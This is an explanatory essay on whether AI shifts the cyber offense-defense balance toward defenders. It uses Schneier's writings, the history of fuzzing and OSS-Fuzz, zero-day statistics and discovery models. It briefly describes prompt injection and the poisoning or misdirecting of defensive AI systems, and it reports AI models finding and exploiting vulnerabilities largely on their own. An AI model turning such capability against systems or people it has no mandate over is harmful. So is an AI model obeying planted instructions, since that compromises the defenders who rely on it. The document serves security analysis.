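# Fuzzing as a precedent for AI vulnerability discovery, and Bruce Schneier's 2018 forecast for defenders

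## What did Schneier argue in 2018?

The offense-defense balance in computer security is how much an attacker must invest to succeed compared with what the defender must invest to prevent it. Security specialists have long held that the balance favors attackers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), a one-page magazine column, the American cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier forecast that artificial intelligence could shift it toward defenders. Others later supported the same conclusion by citing the precedent of fuzzing, which became a standard defensive tool even though attackers could use it too. Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it very many random or mutated inputs and watching for crashes.

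### Flaws, patches and the attacker's advantage

Large programs contain hundreds or thousands of bugs. In his December 2018 essay *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, Schneier attributed this to the market, which, with a few exceptions such as the space shuttle, rewards fast and cheap software over good software. Some of those bugs are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

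A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the software's maintainers do not, so no one is working on a fix. Once the maintainers find out, they can write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the systems where it is installed. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation. During that time, attackers can study the patch to work out what it repairs, then attack systems that still lack it.

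The usual argument for the attacker's advantage follows from this, since an attacker needs only one usable flaw while the defender has to deal with all of them. Arqit's *Network security in the AI era* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, repeats the industry saying that defenders must be right every time and attackers only once, but objects that plenty of organizations do avert major breaches. The saying does overstate the attacker's advantage, because a break-in usually takes several stages (seven in the "cyber kill chain", a common way of dividing them) and the defender can intervene at each.

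Cryptography favors the defender. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so adding one bit takes the defender almost no extra work but doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. Software defenders have no equivalent way to gain an advantage. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) described software security as a fast arms race in which the advantage can change sides overnight and change back the next night.

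### The column, step by step

Schneier's column appeared in the March/April 2018 issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. He began by dividing internet security work into what computers do well and what people do well. Computers have speed, scale and scope. They can launch attacks in milliseconds, infect millions of machines, and scan code or network traffic for known patterns. People can reason. They can tell a real attack from a false alarm, understand and respond to an attack while it is under way, and find new sorts of vulnerabilities. But they are slow, get bored, and cope badly with large amounts of data.

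Schneier's argument depends on the claim that defense is worse off than offense "precisely because of the human components." An attack can run at machine speed, but the response has to wait for a person to notice it, understand it and decide what to do. AI would let computers do the noticing and deciding. Both sides would get better tools, but defenders would gain more because human slowness holds them back more.

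Schneier's column lists four AI capabilities. One is discovering vulnerabilities, which he expected to help attackers exploit flaws and defenders patch them. The others are adapting to an adversary's actions, drawing general lessons from single incidents, and spotting trends in large datasets. Much of this is closer to monitoring a network than to finding bugs in code, and the column doesn't mention fuzzing.

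Schneier wrote that AI "has the capability to tip the scales more toward defense" and called it the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defense "up to par with offense." Parity would be a big improvement on the position he described, but it falls well short of defensive dominance, since attackers would still win often. He added that many of his details were likely to be wrong and that AI would probably bring asymmetries nobody could foresee.

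### Does defense really depend more on people?

Attackers also rely on human work, so AI could save them more time than it saves defenders. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack takes one hour of machine time, and the response takes one hour of machine time plus nine hours of human judgment. An AI that makes those judgments almost instantly cuts the response from ten hours to about one without speeding up the attack, which is the advantage Schneier expected defenders to gain. But the attacker first needs a vulnerability and an exploit. If those take a specialist 200 hours, and the same AI can produce them almost instantly, the attacker's total falls from 201 hours to about one, a larger saving than the defender's.

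The claim is therefore plausible for the attack itself but doubtful once preparation is included. Schneier's own column lists finding new kinds of vulnerabilities among the things humans do well, and attackers have to do that as much as anyone. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, writes that a shortage of labor has always limited discovery on both sides, with attackers and defenders each searching a small part of a very large body of code.

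Schneier's later writing supports the objection. In his June 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, he argued that AI is changing the gap between what attackers know how to do and what they are able to do. The Berkman Klein Center's short summary, *Once, cyber-attacks required great skill. AI is changing that* (2026), quotes him as saying that AI systems still do better in skilled hands but increasingly act "autonomously with only minimal prompting." If scarce skill used to limit the number of capable attackers, AI removes a limit that was protecting defenders.

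Part of the original claim holds, because defenders face human constraints that attackers don't. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, gives the example of an airport computer still running Windows XP because nobody has updated its software, which depends on something older than the iPhone. An attacker's AI doesn't need approval from a change advisory board or a budget for the next fiscal year. But these delays come from institutions, and a machine that reasons faster does not remove them. Defense may well depend more on people than offense does and still benefit less from AI, if those people mostly approve things.

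Schneier has kept the claim, but with a longer timetable. In an interview that Rosenblatt (2026) edited as *How AI can boost defenders*, he granted that attackers gain more in the short term, partly because they have no bureaucracy or procurement. He still expected defenders to gain more in the long term, because attackers already work at computer speed and defenders will eventually match them.

### Fixing flaws before release

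Schneier made the better argument in a December 2018 essay, which he put on his blog the following month. The essay compares what different people could do with the same vulnerability finder. An attacker who finds a flaw uses it to break into systems. A defender who finds the same flaw in software already in use can try to patch it or set up the network to block the exploit, but may be too late with either. A developer who runs the finder while still writing the program permanently removes the flaw before anyone outside has a copy, so there is no patch to distribute and no patch gap.

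Even if attackers have the same tools and rely on human skill just as much, the developer has an advantage because they can search the code first, leaving attackers to search for whatever vulnerabilities remain. Schneier expected, and said he would bet, that in "a decade or so" every compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) would have such a vulnerability-finding tool built in, and that people would look back on software vulnerabilities as a thing of the past.

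He also expected "a dangerous ride" on the way there. The first vulnerability-finding tools would be used on existing software and would give attackers hundreds or thousands of vulnerabilities. Defenders could run the same tools, but many internet-connected devices have no engineering team to write patches and no means of installing them. Developers released the software on those devices before they could check it with these tools, and they will not be able to fix it afterward.

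Even for new software, a vulnerability finder also has to be used by developers to help. A commenter on the essay objected that companies could already buy tools to scan code for vulnerabilities but often didn't because of the money and time required, and that the incentives to ship bad software would remain despite any new tool. Schneier's answer, in effect, is an empirical prediction that machine learning will reduce the money and time needed for checking enough to change the trade-off.

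The developer's tool for finding flaws also has to be about as good as whatever attackers will have later. Software stays in use for years, while AI models improve every few months. Schneier (2026) himself wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that newer models will attack software that older models wrote. A check before release removes only the flaws that the developer's tool can find at the time. A better tool may find others two years later, when the program has the same patch gap as any other existing software.

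### How the forecast changed

In *AIs as Computer Hackers*, an early 2022 column prompted by contests between automated hacking systems, such as the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US defense research agency DARPA ran in 2016, Schneier recalled having predicted in 2018 that AI would benefit defense more, "at least in the short term." That phrase appears in neither of the 2018 texts. In the March/April column he gave no date for the shift, and near the end he quoted the technologist Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. In the December essay he predicted danger first and safety later, the opposite of the order he recalled. A fair test of the forecast has to use the 2018 texts, and in the December version a few bad years for defenders are part of the prediction.

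By October 2025, the years Schneier had expected to be bad for defenders looked close. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, he and the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote that the balance had long favored attackers and that AI agents now threatened "to tip the scales completely." They wrote that defenders could no longer assume they would have time to patch after a vulnerability became known, or that keeping its details quiet would stop attackers from exploiting it. They also expected AI to eventually excel in sophistication as well as speed, scale and scope, whereas in 2018 Schneier had counted sophistication as a human strength.

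The same essay describes how defenders could catch up. AI would first make individual vulnerability researchers more productive, then make their work a routine company operation, then become a stage in software development that finds and fixes flaws before release. Eventually, organizations might patch the software they run without waiting for the vendor. The three authors called all of this speculation.

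In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published that April, Schneier (2026) asked what the outcome would depend on. "Instant software" is his term for programs that an AI writes on demand for one user or organization and that may be discarded after use. Although he set out to take an optimistic view, he still had five unknowns.

| Unknown | Better for defenders if | Better for attackers if |
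|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in closed-source software | AI needs the source code | AI can work from a copy of the shipped product |
| Writing secure code | AI learns to write it reliably | AI goes on reproducing the insecure code it learned from |
| Patching | AI writes and tests patches quickly, and customers install them | testing stays slow and the patch gap stays open |
| The supply of vulnerabilities | the remaining flaws are few and defenders share what they find | subtle flaws are plentiful and attackers coordinate |
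| Trust in defensive AI | defensive systems resist manipulation | attackers can poison or misdirect them |

Schneier expected the attackers' version to come true soon for closed-source software. He was least hopeful that defensive AI could be trusted, because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. Prompt injection may never be fully solved. He still thought the future favored the defender for new software, but he had softened his 2018 forecast. He now called code free of all vulnerabilities "an impossible goal." He thought it was realistic to hope for code with no vulnerabilities that are easy to find, or with essentially none at all if the technology got really good.

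The essay also makes a point about cost that the 2018 texts leave out. An attacker who finds one flaw in a widely used product can spread the expense over every target that runs it. Defenders can spread theirs only by sharing what they find, and fixing a common flaw often requires several vendors to cooperate. Instant software helps defenders because a flaw in a program that only one company uses is worth little elsewhere, and outsiders generally can't get the code.

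Schneier gave two different answers, weeks apart, on whether fixing flaws is easier than exploiting them. He was writing about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. On April 13, Schneier (2026) wrote in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that an AI can find a flaw to fix it more easily than it can find the flaw and build an attack. He thought this gave defenders an edge, but one that would likely shrink. In May, Schneier (2026) wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them.

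The two statements are compatible if "fixing" means something different in each. A model looking at source code can fix a flaw without writing an exploit, which saves a step. Fixing the world's installed software also requires getting the patch onto every machine. Just before the May remark, Schneier had noted that many systems cannot be patched and that many others never receive patches. He still expected the "endgame" to favor defenders, because AI would also get better at writing secure software.

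*What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, which Schneier wrote with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, came between those two pieces. On who benefits, they wrote "The defense eventually, probably," and said it depends on the kind of system. Phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to patch, and suspected flaws in them are fairly easy to verify. Cars, fridges and electrical transformers may be impossible to patch, so their owners should put them behind restrictive firewalls. In large cloud systems with thousands of interacting services, a flaw may be easy to spot in the code but very hard to confirm. Schneier and Raghavan thought a few years of constant hacks might come before defenders benefit.

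His later statements are more guarded. In June 2026, Schneier wrote that it was unclear who would win the arms race. In September, Schneier (2026) relayed in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* an open-source developer's report that their AI agents had found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch existed. The programmer Simon Willison commented that discovery at this speed looks incompatible with open-source maintainers' common practice of keeping a flaw secret while they prepare a patch. Attackers would then not have to wait for the patch gap to open.

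In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, a November essay adapted from an August speech, Schneier (2026) described AI systems as very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, largely on their own. In June, he had said only that a comparable ability to write patches was "probably coming."

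## Who gained when fuzzing automated the search for bugs?

Fuzzing automated much of the search for bugs decades before AI could, so its history helps test Schneier's argument that developers who search first leave few bugs for attackers to find.

### How a fuzzer finds a bug

The original method tests a program with purely random characters and needs no knowledge of it. The program fails only if it crashes or hangs. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the web page of the group that invented the method, explains that a program can pass without responding sensibly, and may even exit quietly. Because this criterion is so crude, a computer can judge each result and run millions of tests unattended.

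Suppose an image viewer reads files that begin with the four characters IMG1, then one byte giving the length of the picture's title, then the title. The viewer copies the title into a 64-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, without checking the length. A 200-byte title runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the data stored after it, which usually crashes the program. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may be able to make the program run their own code instead. Security researchers care about crashes for this reason, though many crashes are of no use to an attacker.

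Purely random input would take a long time to find this bug. The viewer's first check rejects any file that doesn't start with IMG1, and four random bytes match that about once in 4.3 billion tries. At a thousand tries a second, the fuzzer would need 50 days on average just to get past the header.

Coverage-guided fuzzing reaches the bug faster by building on partial successes. The fuzzer runs the program on an input and records which parts of the code it reached. If the input reached something new, the fuzzer keeps it and runs mutated copies, made by changing, adding or deleting bytes. If the viewer checks the header one character at a time, an input beginning with I gets one step further than the rest, so the fuzzer keeps it and soon finds one beginning with IM. Each character takes about 256 tries at the right position, or roughly a thousand for all four. Real fuzzers need more because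 many mutations change the wrong byte, but still far fewer than random guessing would. Once an input passes the header check, the fuzzer soon tries a long title, which crashes the viewer, and saves that input so that a developer can reproduce the crash.

### From a class project to OSS-Fuzz

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set fuzzing as a class project in the fall of 1988. While the first tests were running, the Morris worm disabled much of the early internet by exploiting a write past the end of a buffer, which was also the most common kind of failure in the tests. The resulting 1990 paper reported that random input crashed 25 to 33 percent of the Unix utilities (small standard programs) tested on each system, and it suggested using fuzzing to look for security holes. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*,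 recalled that reviewers had been "outright hostile and insulting."

Miller's group repeated the tests in 1995, 2000 and 2006. In 1995, 9 percent of Linux utilities failed, a far smaller share than on the commercial Unix systems. Windows in 2000 and the Mac in 2006 did no better than Unix overall, although only 7 percent of the Mac's command-line utilities failed. In the 2020 repeat, 12 percent of utilities crashed or hung on Linux (9 of 74), 16 percent on the Mac (12 of 76) and 19 percent on FreeBSD, another Unix system (15 of 78).

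These rates don't show that software got worse, because the largest inputs in 2020 were about a thousand times bigger than before. Three of the nine Linux failures needed inputs larger than any in the earlier studies, and without them the Linux failure rate is 8 percent, close to the 1995 figure. Five utilities that had failed in earlier studies failed again, but none for the same reason. One 2020 crash closely resembles the image viewer's. The source code formatter `indent` copied a comment into a buffer without checking its length. The bug dated from 1994, and the program's developers fixed it in 2018, but the copies on the Mac and FreeBSD systems that Miller and colleagues tested still had it.

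Thirty years of freely available fuzzers had therefore done little to improve these utilities. Some of the bugs were years old, and regularly running even the simplest fuzzer could have caught them much sooner.

Security specialists adopted the method more readily. Microsoft made fuzzing part of its required development process in the mid-2000s, and by 2008 a book on fuzz testing had appeared with a foreword by Miller. In 2013, the security researcher Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free coverage-guided fuzzer that was easy to run on ordinary programs. Google then took over much of the work of fuzzing open-source software. Its free OSS-Fuzz service, launched in December 2016, builds each enrolled project about once a day and fuzzes it on Google's machines.

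Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reports that after five months the service covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By 2025 it covered about 1,300 projects. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in total.

### Catching bugs early

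OSS-Fuzz keeps each report private until the project fixes the bug or 90 days pass, so maintainers normally see the bug before outsiders do. They have mostly used that time well. In the data set collected for *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025), maintainers had fixed 56,173 of 72,660 reported bugs, or 77 percent.

It is harder to establish how early OSS-Fuzz catches bugs, because the main studies seem to disagree. Shirai and colleagues (2026) summarize three of them. Zhu and colleagues found that recent code changes had introduced about 77 percent of some 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs. Ding and colleagues found a median of five days from a bug's introduction to its detection, and about five more to the fix. Keller and colleagues found that bugs existed for a median of 324 days, though developers fixed them within a median of two days of detection.

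Old bugs probably explain much of the difference. Shirai and colleagues showed in 2025 that many bugs were already in the code when projects enrolled. The fuzzer finds a lot of these in its first sessions, so a project that enrolls after ten years can add hundreds of long-lived bugs to the data in a few weeks. Bugs that its developers introduce afterward may last only days. For these newer bugs, fuzzing does roughly what Schneier hoped AI would do. A project that publishes a new version every few months can fix a five-day-old bug before it reaches users, so there is no patch gap.

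Keller and colleagues also found that bug discovery slowed over time in most projects. That could be a sign of saturation, where defenders have found nearly all the vulnerabilities in their software, leaving few for attackers. It could also mean only that this fuzzer, with this setup, has run out of bugs it can find.

### The cost of the next bug

An attacker can download the same fuzzer as the defender and rent more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much the extra machines would help. They ran two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Each program in one group of 25 contained a known vulnerability. They simulated extra machines by rescaling time, so six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share their findings instantly and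 without overhead, which overstates the benefit of having more of them.

Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines. The vulnerabilities that one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes took 512 machines less than a minute. Finding additional bugs in the same time took far more machines, because each additional bug required multiplying their number. For three of six larger programs, even multiplying the machines didn't keep new discoveries coming at a steady rate.

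The reason is that easy bugs go first. Böhme and Falk modeled a simple fuzzer that draws inputs at random. If each input has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of triggering bug *i*, then after *n* inputs the expected number of bugs found is

*S*(*n*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The term (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that all *n* inputs miss bug *i*. Suppose a program has five bugs. One input in a thousand triggers the first, and each of the others is ten times rarer than the one before. A million inputs will almost certainly find the first three bugs, and they have a 63 percent chance of finding the fourth and about a 10 percent chance of finding the fifth. Ten million inputs will almost certainly find the fourth as well and have a 63 percent chance of finding the fifth, so ten times as many inputs find about one more bug on average.

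This protects a defender who has run the same fuzzer for a long time and fixed what it found. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

The protection is weaker against an attacker who wants only one bug. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with twice Google's 2.5 million machines finds a new critical bug at 15 percent or less. But if a hundredfold increase in machines yields five bugs, a doubling yields about 0.75 on average, and 2.5 times as many machines should yield one. Against Google, that means running more than six million machines for a month, which few attackers could afford. The same ratio applies to a small project that has fuzzed its code on one laptop over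 a weekend, so an attacker should need only three laptops to find a new bug in the same time.

The calculation also assumes that both sides use the same fuzzer, and the probabilities change if they don't. The attacker's fuzzer may need only a million inputs to trigger a bug that the defender's would trigger once in a trillion. Finding a known bug again also still takes little computing, so a defender who finds a flaw but doesn't get the patch installed has gained little.

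### How attackers benefited

Attackers who fuzz have no reason to announce it, so the public record probably understates how much they fuzz. It contains clearer evidence of how they can benefit from defenders' fuzzing.

In November 2017, syzbot, a system that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which Android also uses), reported a flaw to public mailing lists. Developers patched several versions of the kernel in February 2018, but the fix never appeared in an Android monthly security bulletin, and many phones never received it. Stone (2019), a researcher at Google's vulnerability team Project Zero, traced this history after learning that attackers were using the flaw. Google Project Zero's *CVE-2019-2215* notes that it is unknown whether they found it before the fuzzer did. But the fuzzer's report had been public for almost two years, and anyone who read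 it could have learned of a flaw that could still be exploited on Google's own Pixel 2.

Incomplete patches can help attackers in a similar way. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 41 zero-days that attackers used in 2022, 17 of them variants of flaws already public. One of those variants, in Firefox, stemmed from a crash that a fuzzer had found and developers had fixed in 2021.

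According to the same review, researchers and attackers were finding the same flaws more often. This helped defenders, because a researcher's report was increasingly likely to break an exploit already in use. Google could not measure how often the two groups found the same flaw, which matters for any estimate of discovery overlap, the share of vulnerabilities found by attackers that defenders also find.

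### Did attacks with zero-days become rarer?

Counts of the zero-days attackers used went up, although attackers should have had fewer available if fuzzing had exhausted the supply of vulnerabilities. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) gives the figures up to 2021, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives those from 2023 onward.

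| Year | Zero-days detected in real attacks |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 28 |
| 2020 | 25 |
| 2021 | 58, later revised to 69 |
| 2022 | 41 at first count |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 |

The 2022 figure is probably too low, since Charrier and colleagues describe a range of 60 to 100 for the whole period since 2021.

These are all zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, and Stone attributed most of the 2021 jump to better detection and disclosure. Apple and Google's Android team had just begun marking which flaws attackers were already using, which added 12 anonymously reported cases that the public would probably never have heard of otherwise. Without those cases, the original 2021 count would still be 46, but twice as many people and organizations reported zero-days in 2021 as in 2020.

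Even a perfect count of the zero-days attackers use would be hard to interpret. If defenders fix flaws faster, attackers need more zero-days to keep the same access, so better security can raise the number. If phishing or old, unpatched flaws work well enough, attackers need fewer zero-days, and the number falls without anyone being safer.

The kinds of software under attack are more informative. Detected zero-days in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, and in 2025 there were at most eight, less than 10 percent of that year's total of 90. Browsers are among the most heavily fuzzed programs, and by 2020 fuzzing had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome alone. Memory corruption, the kind of flaw that fuzzers find best, accounted for 39 of the original 58 cases in 2021 and roughly 32 of the 90 (about 35 percent) in 2025.

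Meanwhile, business software and network equipment reached a record 48 percent of the total in 2025. Many of the flaws in these products were missing checks on input or user permissions. One would expect this if fuzzing had made some software harder to attack and attackers had moved to products with less testing. But the counts don't show how much of the change is due to fuzzing, because browser makers also added sandboxes and other defenses that make bugs harder to exploit, and Charrier and colleagues suspect that attackers have become better at hiding.

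### Bugs that survive

Fuzzing still takes a good deal of human work. Someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test, and keep it working as the code changes. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about 9.4 percent of OSS-Fuzz builds fail. Of 1,311 enrolled projects, only 563 had at least ten recorded bugs. Shirai and colleagues thought that when fuzzing finds almost nothing over a long period, a bad setup is a more likely reason than good code.

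Maintainers also have to write the fixes. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached AI-written patches to some of its reports on memory flaws in C and C++ projects (announced in Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). During the trial phase, Google engineers review each patch before it goes out.

Enrolling a project in OSS-Fuzz can leave most of its code untested. GStreamer, which opens media files on many Linux desktops, had two active fuzzers after seven years of continuous fuzzing, and they reached about 19 percent of its code. In December 2024, a security researcher at GitHub, the code-hosting company, found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* also describes a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library that Ubuntu's standard document viewer used for scanned documents. An attacker could take over a victim's machine if the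 victim opened a malicious file. OSS-Fuzz tested the viewer's PDF library but had left DjVuLibre out of the build.

Even a fuzzer that reached all the code would miss some bugs. GitHub describes a web server function that divides by zero when one field equals 4,312. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without trying that value, and since every line had already run, coverage could no longer guide the search. Other bugs need more data or time than fuzzers allow. One in the library libxml2 requires an input larger than two gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte.

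A basic fuzzer also can't detect a flaw that doesn't cause a crash or hang. If a missing permission check lets one customer see another's records, the program still runs normally and the fuzzer reports no problem. Developers can add tests for particular rules, but they have to think of each rule first.

Fuzzers miss some bugs that they should be good at finding. In September 2023, attackers were exploiting a bug in libwebp, an image library used in Chrome and Safari. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* concluded that it was probably the flaw behind BLASTPASS, an attack on Apple devices. Like the bug in the image viewer, it wrote past the end of a buffer, but Google's fuzzing, including OSS-Fuzz, had missed it, according to SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*. The encryption library OpenSSL has 139 fuzzers, yet an AI system found twelve unknown vulnerabilities in it in late 2025,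 as Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reported.

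## Does the outcome of fuzzing carry over to AI?

Anthropic's security researchers compared AI with fuzzing when the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that large-scale fuzzing did help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, as people had worried it would, but that fuzzers such as AFL later became an essential part of defense. They expected language models to follow the same path "eventually", because defenders would use them to fix bugs before new code ships. They thought attackers could gain more than defenders in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

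Anthropic sells these models, so it benefits if people believe they will make software safer. The comparison with fuzzing is also weak evidence by itself. Defenders' use of fuzzers shows that the tools were useful to them, but not that defenders gained more than attackers, who mostly keep their own fuzzing secret. Whether AI has the same outcome depends on how many flaws there are to find, whether both sides find the same ones, and how quickly defenders fix them.

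### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled a contest in which an attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, in units that each find one flaw on average until none remain. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

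min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The model assumes that the two sides search independently, so on average the defender has missed the same share of the flaws the attacker finds.

If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find 10 at random, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's ten, leaving the attacker nine zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25 zero-days, the most possible when both sides find the same number of flaws. The attacker's total falls back to nine when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. A tool that improves both sides' searches equally therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

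By the same formula, an attacker must find two flaws to expect one zero-day if the defender has found 50, ten if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99.

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to automated vulnerability discovery, treating better tools as more effort by both sides. They called the short-term effect ambiguous. They thought defenders would clearly benefit in the long run if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their software, and find them faster than developers add new ones. They cited Schneier's 2018 column on whether that was plausible.

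The condition about new flaws matters because AI also writes code. If the system has 150 flaws instead of 100 and each side finds 90, the attacker is left with 36 zero-days instead of nine. In *Significant raise of reports*, a March 2026 discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one participant suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped that the surge was clearing a backlog. Another agreed that this made sense, but said it requires checking new code just as closely before accepting it.

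### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is doubtful when both can use the same tools. If each side independently finds 50 of 100 flaws, the discovery overlap is on average 50 percent, and the attacker keeps 25 zero-days. If similar tools raise the overlap to 80 percent, the attacker keeps ten, even though neither side has found more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimized tools might produce more overlap than people searching in their own ways, which would help defenders well before saturation.

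Before modern AI, estimates of the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find were low. In 2015, Katie Moussouris of the bug bounty company HackerOne and researchers from MIT, Harvard and Facebook presented a model of the market for zero-days. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that in this model, the share of an attacker's stockpile that defenders would also find was 9 percent for young software and 0.8 percent for mature software. Moussouris concluded that defenders should pay for better search tools, such as new fuzzers, because these shrink the stockpile much faster than rewards for individual bugs.

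Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, drew a harsher conclusion from low overlap. Publishing a patch opens a patch gap, which is worth accepting only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Let *p* be the chance that they would, *C*<sub>priv</sub> the cost of attacks while only attackers know of the flaw, and *C*<sub>pub</sub> the cost of attacks after it becomes public. Disclosure then reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

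*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, *p* has to be above 80 percent. Rescorla searched a public vulnerability database for evidence that programs were running out of flaws, and found little. On the most favorable reading, half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years. The data could not rule out no depletion at all, in which case the chance of a second person finding the same flaw would be tiny.

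Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leads to the same conclusion as Rescorla's when effort is low, since a defender who has found one flaw in a hundred leaves attackers almost as many to find. The models differ once the defender can find a large share of the flaws. Rescorla also made an exception for research into automatic discovery, which "may very well be worthwhile." His argument doesn't apply to flaws that developers fix before release.

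AI seems to have increased the overlap, at least among people who report bugs. In a message that Willison (2026) quoted in April, the Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list was now receiving duplicate reports every day, "something that never happened before." *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, now tells people to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day." Nobody can count the duplicates in attackers' private collections, but attackers can use many of the same models as researchers, so they probably find many of the same flaws.

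Even the same model can find different flaws if it searches differently. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic had 45 AI agents share a forum while looking for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. According to a summary by the security training company PentesterLab (2026), they found many flaws that agents working on separate assignments had missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models less capable than the best the files containing real flaws that AI had already found, and tested whether they could rediscover those flaws. Repeated scans found more flaws, and dividing the same number of scans among different models found more still, because the models missed partly different flaws.

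A defender who scans once with the best model therefore cannot assume that attackers will find nothing else. Defenders can increase the overlap between their findings and attackers' by scanning repeatedly with several models and search methods, but they then have more reports to check.

High overlap makes slow repair more dangerous. If an attacker is likely to find the same flaw within days, the defender gains little by keeping it secret while preparing a patch. Rescorla's *p* gets closer to 1, which strengthens the case for disclosure. But public attacks would also do more damage if AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits.

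### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, modeled how quickly a search dries up. In their model the number of new flaws found per week falls as a power law,

*R* = *C* × *t*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *t* is the time spent searching, *C* sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly it falls. If α is above 1, the search can find only a limited number of flaws, however long it runs. If α is 1 or less, the total keeps growing. From earlier studies, Lohn and Jackson took an α of about 3 for simple fuzzing and 0.4 for groups of people hunting bugs for rewards.

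In their technical companion paper, Lohn and Jackson estimate *C* as 85.5 for the fuzzer and 6 for the people. Adding up the weekly rates from the end of the first week gives these totals.

| Time since the search began | Flaws found by the fuzzer | Flaws found by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 42 | 30 |
| 1 year | 43 | 97 |
| 10 years | 43 | 416 |

The two data sets came from different software, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A fuzzer that runs ten times as fast finds the same 43 flaws in a tenth of the time, perhaps early enough to fix them before release. Human-style search sped up tenfold finds about four times as many flaws in the same period, and more remain to be found. Lohn and Jackson therefore feared that more creative tools would uncover a constant flow of flaws for attackers to use and defenders to repair, and they favored faster tools instead.

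That advice makes sense if attackers won't have the creative tool or wouldn't otherwise find the flaws. If attackers have the tool too, defenders are no safer for avoiding it. Lohn and Jackson acknowledged that real software can't contain infinitely many flaws, so the human curve must flatten eventually, though perhaps not for many years.

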